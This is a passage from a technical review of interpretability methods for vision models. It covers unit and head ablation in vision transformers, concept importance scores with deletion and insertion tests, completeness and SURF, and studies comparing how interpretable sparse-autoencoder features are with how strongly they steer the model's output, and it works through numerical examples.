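Removing single units from vision transformers also has a limited effect on overall performance. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that vision transformers still classified ImageNet images accurately after the random removal of 30 to 50 per cent of their heads or feedforward neurons. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed each of the 144 heads in a CLIP image encoder in turn and tested how well the model matched images with text. Removing some heads improved the results by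 up to 1.2 per cent. That figure is partly luck because it is the best of 144 results, but removing all the apparently harmful heads together improved performance further on several test sets.

Removing chosen groups of units also does more damage than removing random groups in vision transformers. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traced connected groups of units that represent a concept in three kinds of vision transformer. Removing these groups lowered accuracy by an average of 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of random units. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) selected units by what they respond to. Suppressing the 10 per cent of units in the vision encoder that were most selective for faces impaired face recognition, while suppressing the regions selective for bodies, scenes or objects had little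 effect on it. However, this model was designed to group similar units together, as the brain does, so the damage may be less specific in an ordinary transformer.

Redundancy is common in transformers, but its extent varies. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied attention heads that push vision-language models towards answers based on general knowledge when the picture shows something different. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed the model's answer on some examples, and in 85.5 per cent of these, removing any one head alone did not change it. The figure for PaliGemma 3B was 35.3 per cent, and one head accounted for 60.3 per cent of the group's effect. Removing single heads still reduced the answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, as expected if their contributions add up.

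The finding that early layers matter most only partly carries over to ViT-B. According to *First Attentions Last* (2025), removing attention from the model's first layer lowers accuracy far more than removing it from any later layer except the last.

There is less evidence that a single unit can be vital to a class, as the bed unit is. *ReMem* (2025) identified neurons in the late feedforward blocks of vision transformers that seemed important for recognizing similar images, and suggested that one or a few neurons may specialize in a class. This resembles the results for the last layers of convolutional networks, but it rests largely on inspecting examples. A closer comparison would require removing each neuron in turn and recording the accuracy of each class, as Zhou and colleagues did.

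In *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), models pruned to slightly more than 16 heads reached over 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after further training. The original model may still have used many of the removed heads, because retraining after removal, like the selectivity penalty, only shows what a network can learn to do without.

Transformers also have components that are easy to interpret but unimportant. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review that mainly covers language models, describes a translation model in which some attention heads with clear patterns were dispensable and some with obscure patterns were critical. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports a related problem in the late layers of ViT-B, where the most active features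 increasingly differed from those that drove the classification and tended to suppress the output instead. An analyst who assumed that a class's most active features supported it could therefore get the direction of their influence wrong.

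## Removing and adding concepts in order of importance

Researchers can remove the features of a dictionary just as they remove units, but they have to choose an order. Methods such as ACE and CRAFT score each feature, or "concept", by its importance for a class. To test the scores, researchers remove the features one by one, starting with the highest-scoring. If the ranking is right, the network should quickly stop recognising the class. In the last layer before the output, simple arithmetic gives the best possible ranking, but there is no such guarantee for earlier layers. Researchers also disagree about whether removal is a fair test.

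### Four importance scores

Let u be the list of feature strengths in one image, and let g(u) be the logit of a class when the rest of the network receives the activations uVᵀ, rebuilt from the dictionary. An importance score describes how g depends on each strength uᵢ. Four scores are common:

- Gradient: ∂g/∂uᵢ, the rate at which the logit changes with the feature's strength.
- Gradient×Input: uᵢ × ∂g/∂uᵢ.
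- Integrated Gradients: uᵢ × the average of ∂g/∂uᵢ as all the strengths grow together from zero to their values in the image.
- Total Sobol index: the share of the variation in g that involves feature i when all the strengths vary at random.

TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the gradient for concepts that people define with example images. It trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the examples from those of random images, and represents the concept by the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The TCAV score described earlier is the share of the class's images for which the gradient in this direction is positive. ACE uses its clusters of segments as the examples.

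Because the TCAV score counts only signs, it can't show how much a concept matters. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) points out that "grass" and "dimples" could have the same TCAV score for the class "golf ball" even if one contributed far more to the prediction. It uses Integrated Gradients instead, because the scores that method gives a layer's activations add up to the difference between the image's logit and the logit when those activations are all set to zero.

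To compute Sobol indices, researchers multiply each feature's strength by a separate random number between 0 and 1, record the logit, and repeat this many times. They then calculate the average variance that would remain in the logit if every multiplier except feature i's were fixed, and divide it by the total variance. Fel and colleagues chose this score in *CRAFT* because gradients are noisy, and become noisier in layers further from the output.

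The scores are easiest to compare when the logit is a weighted sum of the strengths, as it is in the last layer. Suppose an image contains three features with strengths 4, 1 and 0.5, and their weights for the class are 1, 3 and −2. The logit is 4 × 1 + 1 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 6.

| Feature | Strength | Gradient (weight) | Gradient×Input | Integrated Gradients | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
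| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0.04 |

The gradient ranks feature 2 first because it has the largest effect per unit of strength. The other scores, except TCAV, rank feature 1 first because it contributes most to this image. TCAV gives features 1 and 2 the same score of 100 per cent and feature 3 a score of zero, because the gradient in a linear layer is the same for every image.

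Sobol indices don't show the direction of an effect. In a linear layer they are proportional to the squares of the contributions, so if feature 3 contributed −5 instead of −1, it would have the highest index even though it lowers the class score.

The importance scores differ more when the output is not a simple sum. For the capped pair of redundant units described earlier, the output is 3 × min(1, A + B), and both units are at 1. A small change to either unit has no effect, so the gradient and Gradient×Input are both zero. Integrated Gradients gives each unit 1.5, because the output rises until both units reach 0.5 and is flat after that. Each unit has a Sobol index of 0.6. The indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the two units. Integrated Gradients and Sobol indices can therefore reveal redundant features that the gradient would miss.

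### ACE's removal experiment

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's ranking of concepts with two measures that other researchers had designed for pixels. The smallest sufficient concepts are the smallest set that lets the network predict the class, and the smallest destroying concepts are the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong. These sets can differ in size. If either of two concepts is enough for the prediction, the smallest sufficient set contains only one of them, but both must be removed to make the prediction wrong.

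The researchers took 1,000 validation images from the 100 classes they had analysed, cut each into segments, and assigned every segment to the concept whose examples it most resembled. They then added or removed concepts in order of their TCAV scores, and for comparison in random and reverse order, and recorded the network's accuracy. With only the five highest-scoring concepts visible, accuracy reached about 80 per cent of its original level. With those five removed, the network misclassified more than 80 per cent of the images it had classified correctly.

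They did not search for the smallest sets, so five is an upper limit. For some images, a smaller set outside the top five might have been enough.

Removing a concept that covers half the picture will usually hurt the network's predictions more than removing one that covers a corner, and comparing with a random order does not correct for this. ACE also segments each image at three levels, so every pixel belongs to three segments, which may represent different concepts. Removing a segment that shows a whole van, for example, also removes its wheels and logo. The experiment is good evidence that the top five concepts together cover what the network needs, but weaker evidence about any one of them.

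To test sufficiency further, the researchers made 100 images per class by placing examples of the class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. The network recognised more than 80 per cent of these images for 20 classes, including "zebra", and more than 40 per cent for over half of the classes. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1 per cent of the time (the paper gives 0.001 per cent, probably a mistake for the fraction 0.001). So for many classes, the network can recognise the class from these concepts even when they are not in their usual arrangement.

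### Deletion and insertion curves

Removing pixels tests the image regions that contain a concept. To test the features themselves, Fel and colleagues adapted three measures from research on pixels in their 2023 paper on dictionary learning:

- C-Deletion: set the features' strengths to zero one at a time, starting with the most important, and record the output after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better.
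- C-Insertion: start with every strength at zero and restore the features, again starting with the most important. A larger area is better.
- C-μFidelity: remove random groups of features, all of the same size. For each group, compare the drop in output with the sum of the features' importance scores. The measure is the correlation between the two.

The paper's main text describes inserting features in increasing order of importance, but its proof inserts the most important features first. The proof's order must be the intended one, since otherwise a good ranking would produce a small area.

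In the example with a logit of 6, the curves are:

| Test and ranking | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion by gradient (2, 1, 3) | 6 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| Deletion by Gradient×Input (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Insertion by gradient (2, 1, 3) | 0 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Insertion by Gradient×Input (1, 2, 3) | 0 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 14 |

The area is the sum of the averages of neighbouring values. For deletion by gradient, this is 4.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 5. Gradient×Input does better on both tests because it starts with the feature that contributes most. The last feature contributes negatively to the class logit, so deleting it raises the logit from −1 to 0.

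For C-μFidelity, we can remove the features in pairs. Removing features 1 and 2 lowers the logit by 7, removing 1 and 3 lowers it by 3, and removing 2 and 3 lowers it by 2. The Gradient×Input scores of these pairs also sum to 7, 3 and 2, so their correlation with the logit drops is 1. The gradients sum to 4, −1 and 1, which gives a correlation of only 0.83.

In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues used similar curves to compare Sobol indices with TCAV scores on more than 100,000 images. Ranking by Sobol index produced steeper curves for both deletion and insertion, and they report the same result for dictionaries learned with other methods. This supports their choice of Sobol indices, but the test and the index both depend on weakening features in the dictionary and recording the output, which gives Sobol indices an advantage over a gradient-based score like TCAV.

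The 2023 study compared eight importance scores in four blocks of a ResNet50 and averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes. All three measures improved towards the end of the network. This may be because the importance of later features is easier to estimate. But the dictionaries also differed between blocks, and the last block's dictionary tended to be the best on the researchers' other measures, such as reconstruction error.

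### Why four methods are optimal in the last layer

Fel and colleagues proved that four methods give the best possible results on all three measures when the dictionary describes the penultimate layer (the last one before the output). The four are Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion (the drop in output when one feature is removed) and RISE (the average output over random maskings that keep the feature).

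The proof relies on the fact that if feature i contributes cᵢ = uᵢ × (vᵢ·w) to the logit, removing a group of features lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions. Removing the *n* features with the largest contributions therefore lowers it the most for any *n*, so a single ranking is best at every step. Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all equal cᵢ. (The paper's derivation gives half of cᵢ for Integrated Gradients, apparently by mistake, but this doesn't change the ranking.) RISE equals half of cᵢ plus a constant that is the same for every feature, so it gives the same ranking. C-μFidelity correlates two quantities that are sums of the same contributions, apart from scale and a constant, so the correlation is 1.

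The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which ignores a feature's strength, or Sobol indices, which ignore the sign of its contribution. VarGrad, another method in the study, scores a feature by how much its gradient varies when researchers add noise to the strengths. This layer is linear, so the gradient never varies and VarGrad cannot rank the features.

Without linearity, there may be no best ranking. Suppose the capped pair is joined by a third feature C, so that the score is 3 × min(1, A + B) + 2C. If all three features have a strength of 1, the score is 5. Removing C does more damage than removing either other feature, lowering the score to 3. But the most damaging pair to remove is A and B, which lowers the score to 2, while removing C and either of the others lowers it only to 3. A ranking that is best after one removal therefore can't be best after two. The theorem doesn't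 cover earlier layers, where such interactions are common.

Even in the last layer, the four methods are optimal only in a narrow sense. They calculate exactly what the tests measure, which is how the logit changes when features are removed, so they would be just as optimal for a dictionary of meaningless directions. The theorem also concerns only one class's logit. Removing a feature changes the logits of other classes too, so the ranking that lowers the logit fastest may not lower the class's probability fastest.

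### Prevalence and reliability

All four scores apply to single images, but analysts often want to know which features matter for a class. Averaging a score over images doesn't show whether a feature matters a little in all of them or a lot in a few. Fel and colleagues therefore describe a feature's importance to a class with two numbers. Prevalence is the share of images in which the feature is the most important one, and reliability is the network's accuracy on those images.

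For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important feature in 90 per cent of the images. A pile of round, yellow objects was the most important in far fewer, and the network classified only 40 per cent of those correctly. The same analysis suggests that the network mistook an orange for a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof for one because of its wedge shape.

If prevalence is a share of images, overall accuracy is the sum of each feature's prevalence times its reliability. This helps show which problems are worth fixing. For example, the pile is the top feature in at most 10 per cent of the lemon images, so mistakes on those images affect at most 6 per cent of the total.

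Low reliability does not prove that a feature causes the network's errors. Pictures of piled fruit may be harder to classify, whichever feature the network relies on. Both numbers also cover only the top feature, even if the second feature is almost as important.

### Completeness

A correct ranking can still leave out most of what the model uses, because the dictionary may not contain it. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for a whole set of concepts. They measure how strongly each part of an image matches each concept and set weak matches to zero. A small neural network learns to rebuild the layer's activations from these numbers alone, and the rest of the original model then classifies the result. The score is

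completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance accuracy)/(model accuracy − chance accuracy)

For example, suppose a model that distinguishes 50 kinds of animal is right 90 per cent of the time, and 72 per cent when it receives only the concepts. Chance accuracy is 2 per cent, so completeness is (72 − 2)/(90 − 2), or about 0.80.

The completeness of a set of features can't always be divided neatly among its members. Suppose two features are each present in half of the images, independently, and the model outputs "yes" if exactly one of them is present. Neither feature alone helps predict the output, so each has a completeness of 0, but the pair has a completeness of 1. Yeh and colleagues argue that TCAV scores could miss such features because TCAV assumes a simple relationship between each concept and the output.

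To divide the credit, the researchers use Shapley values, a method from game theory. Their score, ConceptSHAP, is the average gain in completeness from adding a concept to those already added, across every possible order. Each feature gets 0.5 in the example, and so does each unit in the capped pair, where either unit is enough. The scores always add up to the completeness of the whole set. The 53 concepts they found for a dataset of 50 animal classes form about 9 quadrillion subsets, which is too many to compute, so in practice ConceptSHAP has to be estimated from a sample.

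The researchers also used completeness as a training target when searching for concepts. They tested this on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the labels. Twenty people looked at the image patches closest to each discovered concept and named the shape they shared. They identified all five relevant shapes with the new method, compared with an average of 3.9 for principal components, 3.8 for k-means and 3.0 for a version of ACE. This is an unusually direct test of whether a method finds features that are both coherent and important, because the researchers knew which shapes mattered, but the shapes were much simpler than anything in photographs.

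High completeness alone is easy to achieve. All the units of a layer together contain everything the later layers receive, so a large enough set of directions can be complete even if none of them is coherent. The network that rebuilds the activations may also compensate for poorly chosen concepts. And because the score compares accuracies, a model that receives only the concepts could score high while making different mistakes from the original model.

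### Objections to deletion

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that deletion tests are unreliable. They found that every method they reviewed had been evaluated with a different test, which makes the published results hard to compare. The deletion tests alone remove concepts in five ways:

| Method | What is removed | What replaces it |
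|---|---|---|
| ACE | Pixels | Plain grey |
| MCD, which represents a concept by several directions | Pixels | Content painted in to match the surroundings |
| HU-MCD, a version of MCD that segments the image first | Pixels | A mask that the network mostly ignores |
| CDISCO, which uses principal directions of variation | Pixels, or the model's weights for the concept | Grey, or zero |
| CRAFT | The feature's strength | Zero |

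Setting a feature's strength to zero may not remove the feature. In a dictionary from NMF or a sparse autoencoder, zero means that the feature is inactive, but principal components can have negative strengths, so zero is just one value in the middle of their range. Setting a strength to zero may also remove too little if the dictionary contains redundant features. If feature directions overlap, deleting one feature also changes how strongly later layers respond to the features it overlaps with.

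Deletion can also create activations that no real image produces. If the fur feature is removed from the activations for a photograph of a dog, the result may not match any possible photograph, and nothing in training determined how the network should respond to it. The output might then drop more because the activations are unusual than because fur is important. Kumar and Ahuja cite an earlier study of input features that altered a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. The altered model still relied on an undesirable feature for ordinary inputs, but the explanations no longer revealed it.

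Another weakness of tests like C-Deletion is that they start from the reconstruction uVᵀ, which can be quite different from the layer's real activations. Suppose the model's real logit in the worked example is 8 but the reconstruction gives 6, because the other 2 points come from something outside the dictionary. Gradient×Input would still have the best possible deletion curve, and the test would not show that a quarter of the logit is unexplained. Researchers can reduce this problem by subtracting only the deleted feature from the real activations, which leaves the reconstruction error in place. They should also report how much the output changes when the reconstruction replaces the activations, before anything is deleted.

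### Predicting the output without deleting anything

Kumar and Ahuja propose an alternative called SURF, which treats the explanation as a formula and checks whether it gives the model's output. For each class, they multiply each concept's strength by its importance and add up the results. They then compare these sums with the model's logits for all classes. They also convert both to probabilities and take half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

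They argue that the formula should be simple because it represents what a person would have to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. It should also use the importance scores, since the person sees these too. In their view, two earlier measures meet neither requirement. ICE, which uses NMF and TCAV scores, rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them to the model. Yeh and colleagues' completeness score does the same with a trained network.

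To compare the measures, the researchers used a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs into 101 categories. They began with a perfect explanation made from the model's own output weights. They then replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and finally replaced the concepts as well. The table shows the error in the probabilities.

| Formula | Perfect explanation | Random importance | Random concepts and importance |
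|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| Yeh and colleagues | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

Only SURF's error rises at each step. ICE's measure can't detect wrong importance scores because it doesn't use them. The formula from Yeh and colleagues gave its best result with random concepts, the opposite of what it should do. However, its high error on the perfect explanation is probably a failure of training. The small network could in principle have learned to reproduce the logits exactly, just by multiplying one number by a suitable fixed vector. The last row therefore shows that the measure can be unreliable in practice, but not that the idea of completeness is wrong.

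The researchers then used SURF to evaluate seven methods, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of these methods is faithful to the model, but the second column suggests a less severe reading. CRAFT's error is almost the same as that of random concepts (0.883), but its formula picks the model's top class 90.6 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent for random concepts. CRAFT therefore usually identifies the top class, even though it captures very little about the size of the logits.

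Part of the reason is that SURF needs importance scores on a particular scale. In the worked example, the gradients 1, 3 and −2 give the correct logit of 6. The Gradient×Input scores would give 4 × 4 + 1 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 18.5, because they already include the strengths, and the Sobol indices would give about 2.8. Yet both sets of scores rank the features in the best order for deletion. CRAFT uses Sobol indices as its importance scores, and these aren't designed to add up to a logit. For MCD and HU-MCD, the researchers themselves set the importance of each direction to its weight for the class, which is the right scale for SURF. That choice may explain some of these two methods' advantage. Using the same kind of importance score for every method would show how much of the error is due to the concepts.

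SURF also counts errors on every class. Most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, but SURF also applies those concepts to images of the other 100 classes. The researchers give this as one reason for the large errors. The test is fair for an explanation of the whole output, but harsh for a method meant to explain why the network recognised a particular class.

The results also depend on the network. CRAFT's formula matched the network's top class only 51.0 per cent of the time for VGG11 and 8.4 per cent for InceptionV3. The sparse autoencoder had the smallest error in the logits for both networks, but its agreement on the top class fell to 62.4 and 72.0 per cent, below MCD's 83.3 and 89.1 per cent. When a vision transformer was used to estimate people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's formula differed from the model's estimates by an average of 3.67 years,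 while the model's estimates differed from the true ages by an average of 5.14 years.

When given more concepts, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, while CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO barely improved or became worse on at least one measure. HU-MCD did better than MCD only when both had few concepts, although a deletion test in the paper that introduced HU-MCD had favoured HU-MCD more generally.

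### Making deletion tests more reliable

SURF works only in the last layer because its formula assumes that contributions are additive. In earlier layers, researchers still need to delete features, and they have several ways to answer the objections to doing so.

If a network does badly only because the altered inputs are unfamiliar, training it on such inputs should solve the problem. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed this for pixels in 2019. They removed the pixels that an attribution method rated most important from all the training images, trained a new network, and measured how much accuracy fell. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. But the new network may learn to use features that the original ignored, so the result is better evidence of which information the task requires than of what the original network uses.

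Instead of setting a feature to zero, researchers can impute it, which means replacing it with a value that is plausible given the rest of the image. Ideally, they would average the model's output over many such values, which Kumar and Ahuja consider more accurate but computationally demanding. MCD uses less computation by painting in replacement pixels. The choice of replacement affects the result, though. If the painting tool fills a gap in a dog's coat with more fur, the test will underestimate the importance of fur.

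*Regenerated inputs.* Researchers can also edit the photograph with an image generator and pass the new picture through the whole network. Klotz and colleagues made such edits to test what features respond to. A good edit produces realistic activations in every layer. However, removing a ball from a photograph changes every feature that responds to balls, so the change in output can't be attributed to one direction in one layer.

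The simplest way to test whether unusual activations explain the damage is to compare the deletion with a random change of the same size. If they do explain it, the random change should do about as much damage as deleting the important feature. Size here means how far the activations move, not the number of features deleted. In the worked example, if the directions have length 1, deleting feature 1 moves the activations by 4 units and deleting feature 3 moves them by only 0.5.

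A random direction is an easy control to beat in the last layer. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations there, and a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with a class's weights, so moving along it hardly changes the logit. A harder control is to delete another feature from the same dictionary that is about equally strong in the same image. ACE uses a similar control, taking concepts in random order, but doesn't match them by size. If deleting the supposedly important feature does much more damage than deleting a matched one, the damage is probably not due only to the altered activations being unusual.

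## Studies that measure coherence and influence together

Researchers have to measure coherence and influence on the same features to find out whether coherent features are the ones that drive the output. Kulkarni and colleagues did this for every feature of a large SAE and found almost no relationship between the two. Three other studies give more encouraging results, but their evidence is less direct because they examine a few chosen features or compare averages for whole dictionaries.

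Some researchers measure a feature's influence by amplifying it and others by deleting it, and the two tests can give conflicting results for the same feature.

### Two scores for every feature

Kulkarni and colleagues trained their SAE on the 22nd layer of a CLIP image encoder. To score interpretability, they used an automatic labelling method called CLIP-Dissect:

1. Choose a list of concepts. The researchers used the 1,197 names in Broden, the dataset behind Network Dissection.
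2. Have CLIP calculate how well each name fits each image in a test collection.
3. Compare these values with the feature's activations on the same images, and label the feature with the concept that matches best.
4. Use the strength of the best match as the interpretability score.

Steerability is how far amplifying a feature moves the output towards the feature's label. For the white-image test described earlier, the researchers used LLaVA, which passes CLIP's patch vectors to a language model. They set the feature's strength to 50 in every patch, then scored how close LLaVA's one-word output was in meaning to the label. A feature labelled "dishwasher" produced "Dishwasher", one labelled "plant" produced "Fruit", and one labelled "rubble" produced "Shadow".

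### Comparing the overlap with chance

With each score's average as the cutoff, 38.7 per cent of the features were interpretable, 43.9 per cent were steerable, and 18.8 per cent were both. If the two properties were independent, we would expect 17.0 per cent (0.387 × 0.439) to be both.

In their appendix, the researchers repeated the analysis with two other models. The first was a version of LLaVA that uses DINOv2 instead of CLIP. Of its 65,536 SAE features, 19.8 per cent scored high on both interpretability and steerability, 23.4 per cent only on interpretability, 23.8 per cent only on steerability, and 33.1 per cent on neither. The second was UnCLIP, which generates a new picture from CLIP's representation of an existing one. The researchers also tried lowering the original model's steerability cutoff from 0.232 to 0.173, the average score of CLIP's own units.

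The expected shares and correlations in this table follow from the published percentages:

| Model | Interpretable (%) | Steerable (%) | Both (%) | Both, if unrelated (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 38.7 | 43.9 | 18.8 | 17.0 | 0.08 |
| LLaVA with DINOv2 | 43.2 | 43.6 | 19.8 | 18.8 | 0.04 |
| UnCLIP | 26.4 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 14.4 | −0.12 |
| LLaVA with CLIP, lower cutoff | 38.7 | 72.6 | 29.1 | 28.1 | 0.05 |

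The correlation is between the two yes-or-no properties, so it would be 0 if they were unrelated. Whether a feature is interpretable barely predicts whether it is steerable, and in UnCLIP the interpretable features were slightly less likely to be steerable than the rest. Splitting scores into high and low typically weakens a correlation by about a third, but the relationship is weak in every row even after allowing for that.

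The weak correlation between the two scores is more informative than the small share of features that are high on both, which Kulkarni and colleagues emphasise. That share depends heavily on the cutoffs. In the original model, it could not have exceeded 38.7 per cent even if every interpretable feature had been steerable. The lower cutoff raised it from 18.8 to 29.1 per cent without making the relationship stronger.

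One word in reply to one prompt is a noisy measure of influence, which could hide a real relationship. The method could also overstate the correlation, because LLaVA's steerability score depends on the label from CLIP-Dissect. A feature that matches no label well is more likely to have a wrong one, which lowers its steerability score too. The UnCLIP test avoids this problem by comparing the generated picture with the feature's top-activating images instead of its label. It was also the only test with a negative correlation, although UnCLIP differs from LLaVA in many other ways.

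Steerability may also depend on the model that receives the features. The researchers trained units to represent named concepts in both LLaVA and UnCLIP. Across 1,329 shared concepts, the correlation between steerability in the two systems was only 0.06. The systems use different versions and layers of CLIP, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the receiving model. Still, the result suggests that a feature that steers one system may not steer another.

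### Features that are low on both scores

The main paper describes the features that are low on both scores as largely inactive, with little effect on meaning or behaviour. A test in the appendix suggests otherwise. The researchers set each feature to zero in turn and measured how much the SAE's reconstruction error increased:

| Group of features | Average increase in error (millionths) |
|---|---|
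| Low on both | 16 |
| Only steerable | 11 |
| High on both | 3.9 |
| Only interpretable | 1.4 |

On average, features that were low on both scores mattered about four times as much for reconstruction as those that were high on both. Some of the low-scoring features may be active in many images but respond to patterns too general for any label. A few very active features could also account for most of the average. Either way, an analyst can't dismiss this group as unused. However, the test does not measure how much the features matter to the output.

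### Pruning by both scores

Kulkarni and colleagues used their scores to improve the SAE. They summed each feature's two scores, kept the 30,000 features with the highest totals and deleted the rest. They then added about 2,200 new units, each trained to represent a named concept that the remaining features lacked. They also trained these units to restore the reconstruction quality lost in the deletion and to produce activations in which the named concept could be detected again.

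| Features | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Deleted features | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| Kept features | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| New concept units | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Kept features and new units together | 0.244 | 0.250 |

Across all their models and measures, the researchers report average gains of 32.1 per cent in interpretability and 14.5 per cent in steerability. In the table, nearly all the gain comes from leaving the worst features out of the average. The kept features score 0.238 and 0.252 without any new units. The new units are more interpretable than the kept features but less steerable, so adding them slightly lowers the average steerability. Pruning is useful to someone who wants a shorter list of features, but it doesn't make any single feature more coherent or influential.

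The researchers also pruned by one score at a time:

| Score used for pruning | Interpretability | Steerability | CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0.154 | 0.203 | 74.07 |
| Interpretability | 0.233 | 0.220 | 73.39 |
| Steerability | 0.167 | 0.269 | 70.99 |
| Both | 0.244 | 0.250 | 73.78 |

Selecting steerable features raised interpretability by only 0.013, and the new concept units could account for most of that. Selecting interpretable features raised steerability by 0.017. These small gains support the finding that the two properties are almost unrelated, and they don't depend on the cutoff the researchers chose between high and low.

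The last column gives CLIP's accuracy when it classifies images from the SAE's reconstructions. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 points when the researchers used both scores to select and delete more than half the features. The deleted features may still have been important, because the new units had learned to compensate for their removal.

### What a feature can do and what it does

Coherence and influence can diverge partly because they concern different steps in the computation. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) distinguishes explanations of how an input activates a unit from explanations of how the unit's activation affects the output. Later layers may not use a feature that responds to a clear pattern, and may depend on one that responds to a confusing mixture of patterns.

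Top-activating images can also be a poor guide to when a feature matters. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that a unit's highest activations account for only a very small part of its causal effect. Lower activations are much more common, and the images that cause them are often very different from the top-activating ones. The images people use to judge coherence may therefore not be the ones where the unit has most of its influence.

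The choice of influence test matters as well. Consider four invented cases in which a class score depends on the strength *u* of one feature:

| Case | Class score | *u* in this image | Gradient | Gradient×Input | Drop after deletion | Rise when *u* is set to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | *u* | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 48 |
| Absent | *u* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Capped | 3 × min(1, *u*) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
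| Dormant | 3 × max(0, *u* − 10) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

Deletion measures a feature's effect in a particular image, so it correctly assigns no effect to the absent feature, which can't have contributed to the prediction. Amplification measures the effect a feature could have, so it finds a large one even if the feature is absent. The gradient fails to detect the capped feature's effect, just as it did with the capped pair of redundant units.

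The dormant feature has the largest effect under amplification, but if its strength never exceeds 10 in a real image, it never affects the model's ordinary predictions. Strong amplification can also produce activations unlike those of any real image. Transformers rescale each vector before most of their computations, so setting a feature far above its usual strength shrinks everything else in the rescaled vector.

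Steerability is therefore weak evidence of importance. Kulkarni and colleagues amplified features in a white image, where most of them would normally be absent, so their test could not distinguish the absent feature from the dormant one. It could also miss the capped feature, because amplification would raise its score only from 0 to 3, which might be too little to change LLaVA's one-word answer.

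Deletion can miss an important feature when a redundant one can take its place. It is still the better first test for explaining a prediction, because the aim is to find what the model used in that image. Amplification is the better test for someone who wants to control the output.

### Editing features in real images

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, changed SAE features in photographs and observed the effect on the prediction. Their procedure has six steps:

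1. Encode the activations x of a patch as feature strengths, and reconstruct them.
2. Record the reconstruction error, which is the difference between x and its reconstruction.
3. Change the strength of the chosen feature.
4. Reconstruct the activations from the altered strengths.
5. Add the recorded error back.
6. Compare the model's output before and after the change.

If the feature's direction is *v* and its strength changes from *u* to *u*′, the new activations are

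x′ = x + (*u*′ − *u*)*v*

Everything else cancels out, so the edit changes only the amount of the chosen feature. This avoids the problem with deletion tests that start from an SAE's reconstruction.

In one example, a classifier built on CLIP recognised a blue jay in a photograph. The researchers selected the bird's wing and found an SAE feature whose top-activating images showed blue feathers. When they reduced this feature, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. The feature's top images share a clear pattern, and reducing the feature changed the prediction in the way that pattern suggests.

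In another example, the researchers trained a simple classifier on DINOv2's activations to label each part of a scene. They then suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a beach photograph. The classifier relabelled the sand as "earth, ground" or "water", and the rest of the picture hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the features are functionally independent. But if suppression means setting the feature's strength to zero, it would have barely changed patches without sand, where the feature was already weak or absent. Their labels would then have stayed the same even if the sand feature's direction overlapped with those of other features. Adding the sand feature to those patches would test independence better.

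These examples show that some SAE features are both coherent and important, but they don't show how common these are. Stevens and colleagues searched for suitable features by hand and report individual cases, not success rates. They also don't compare the edits with equally large changes to other features. To estimate how often a coherent feature is important, researchers could pick features at random, predict from each one's examples how editing it should change the output, and count how often the prediction is right.

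### Deletion and coherence across 54 SAEs

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) tested whether deleting features has a greater effect in SAEs whose features are more coherent. It introduced the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) to measure coherence. Unlike the MonoSemanticity score, TMS needs no separate image encoder.

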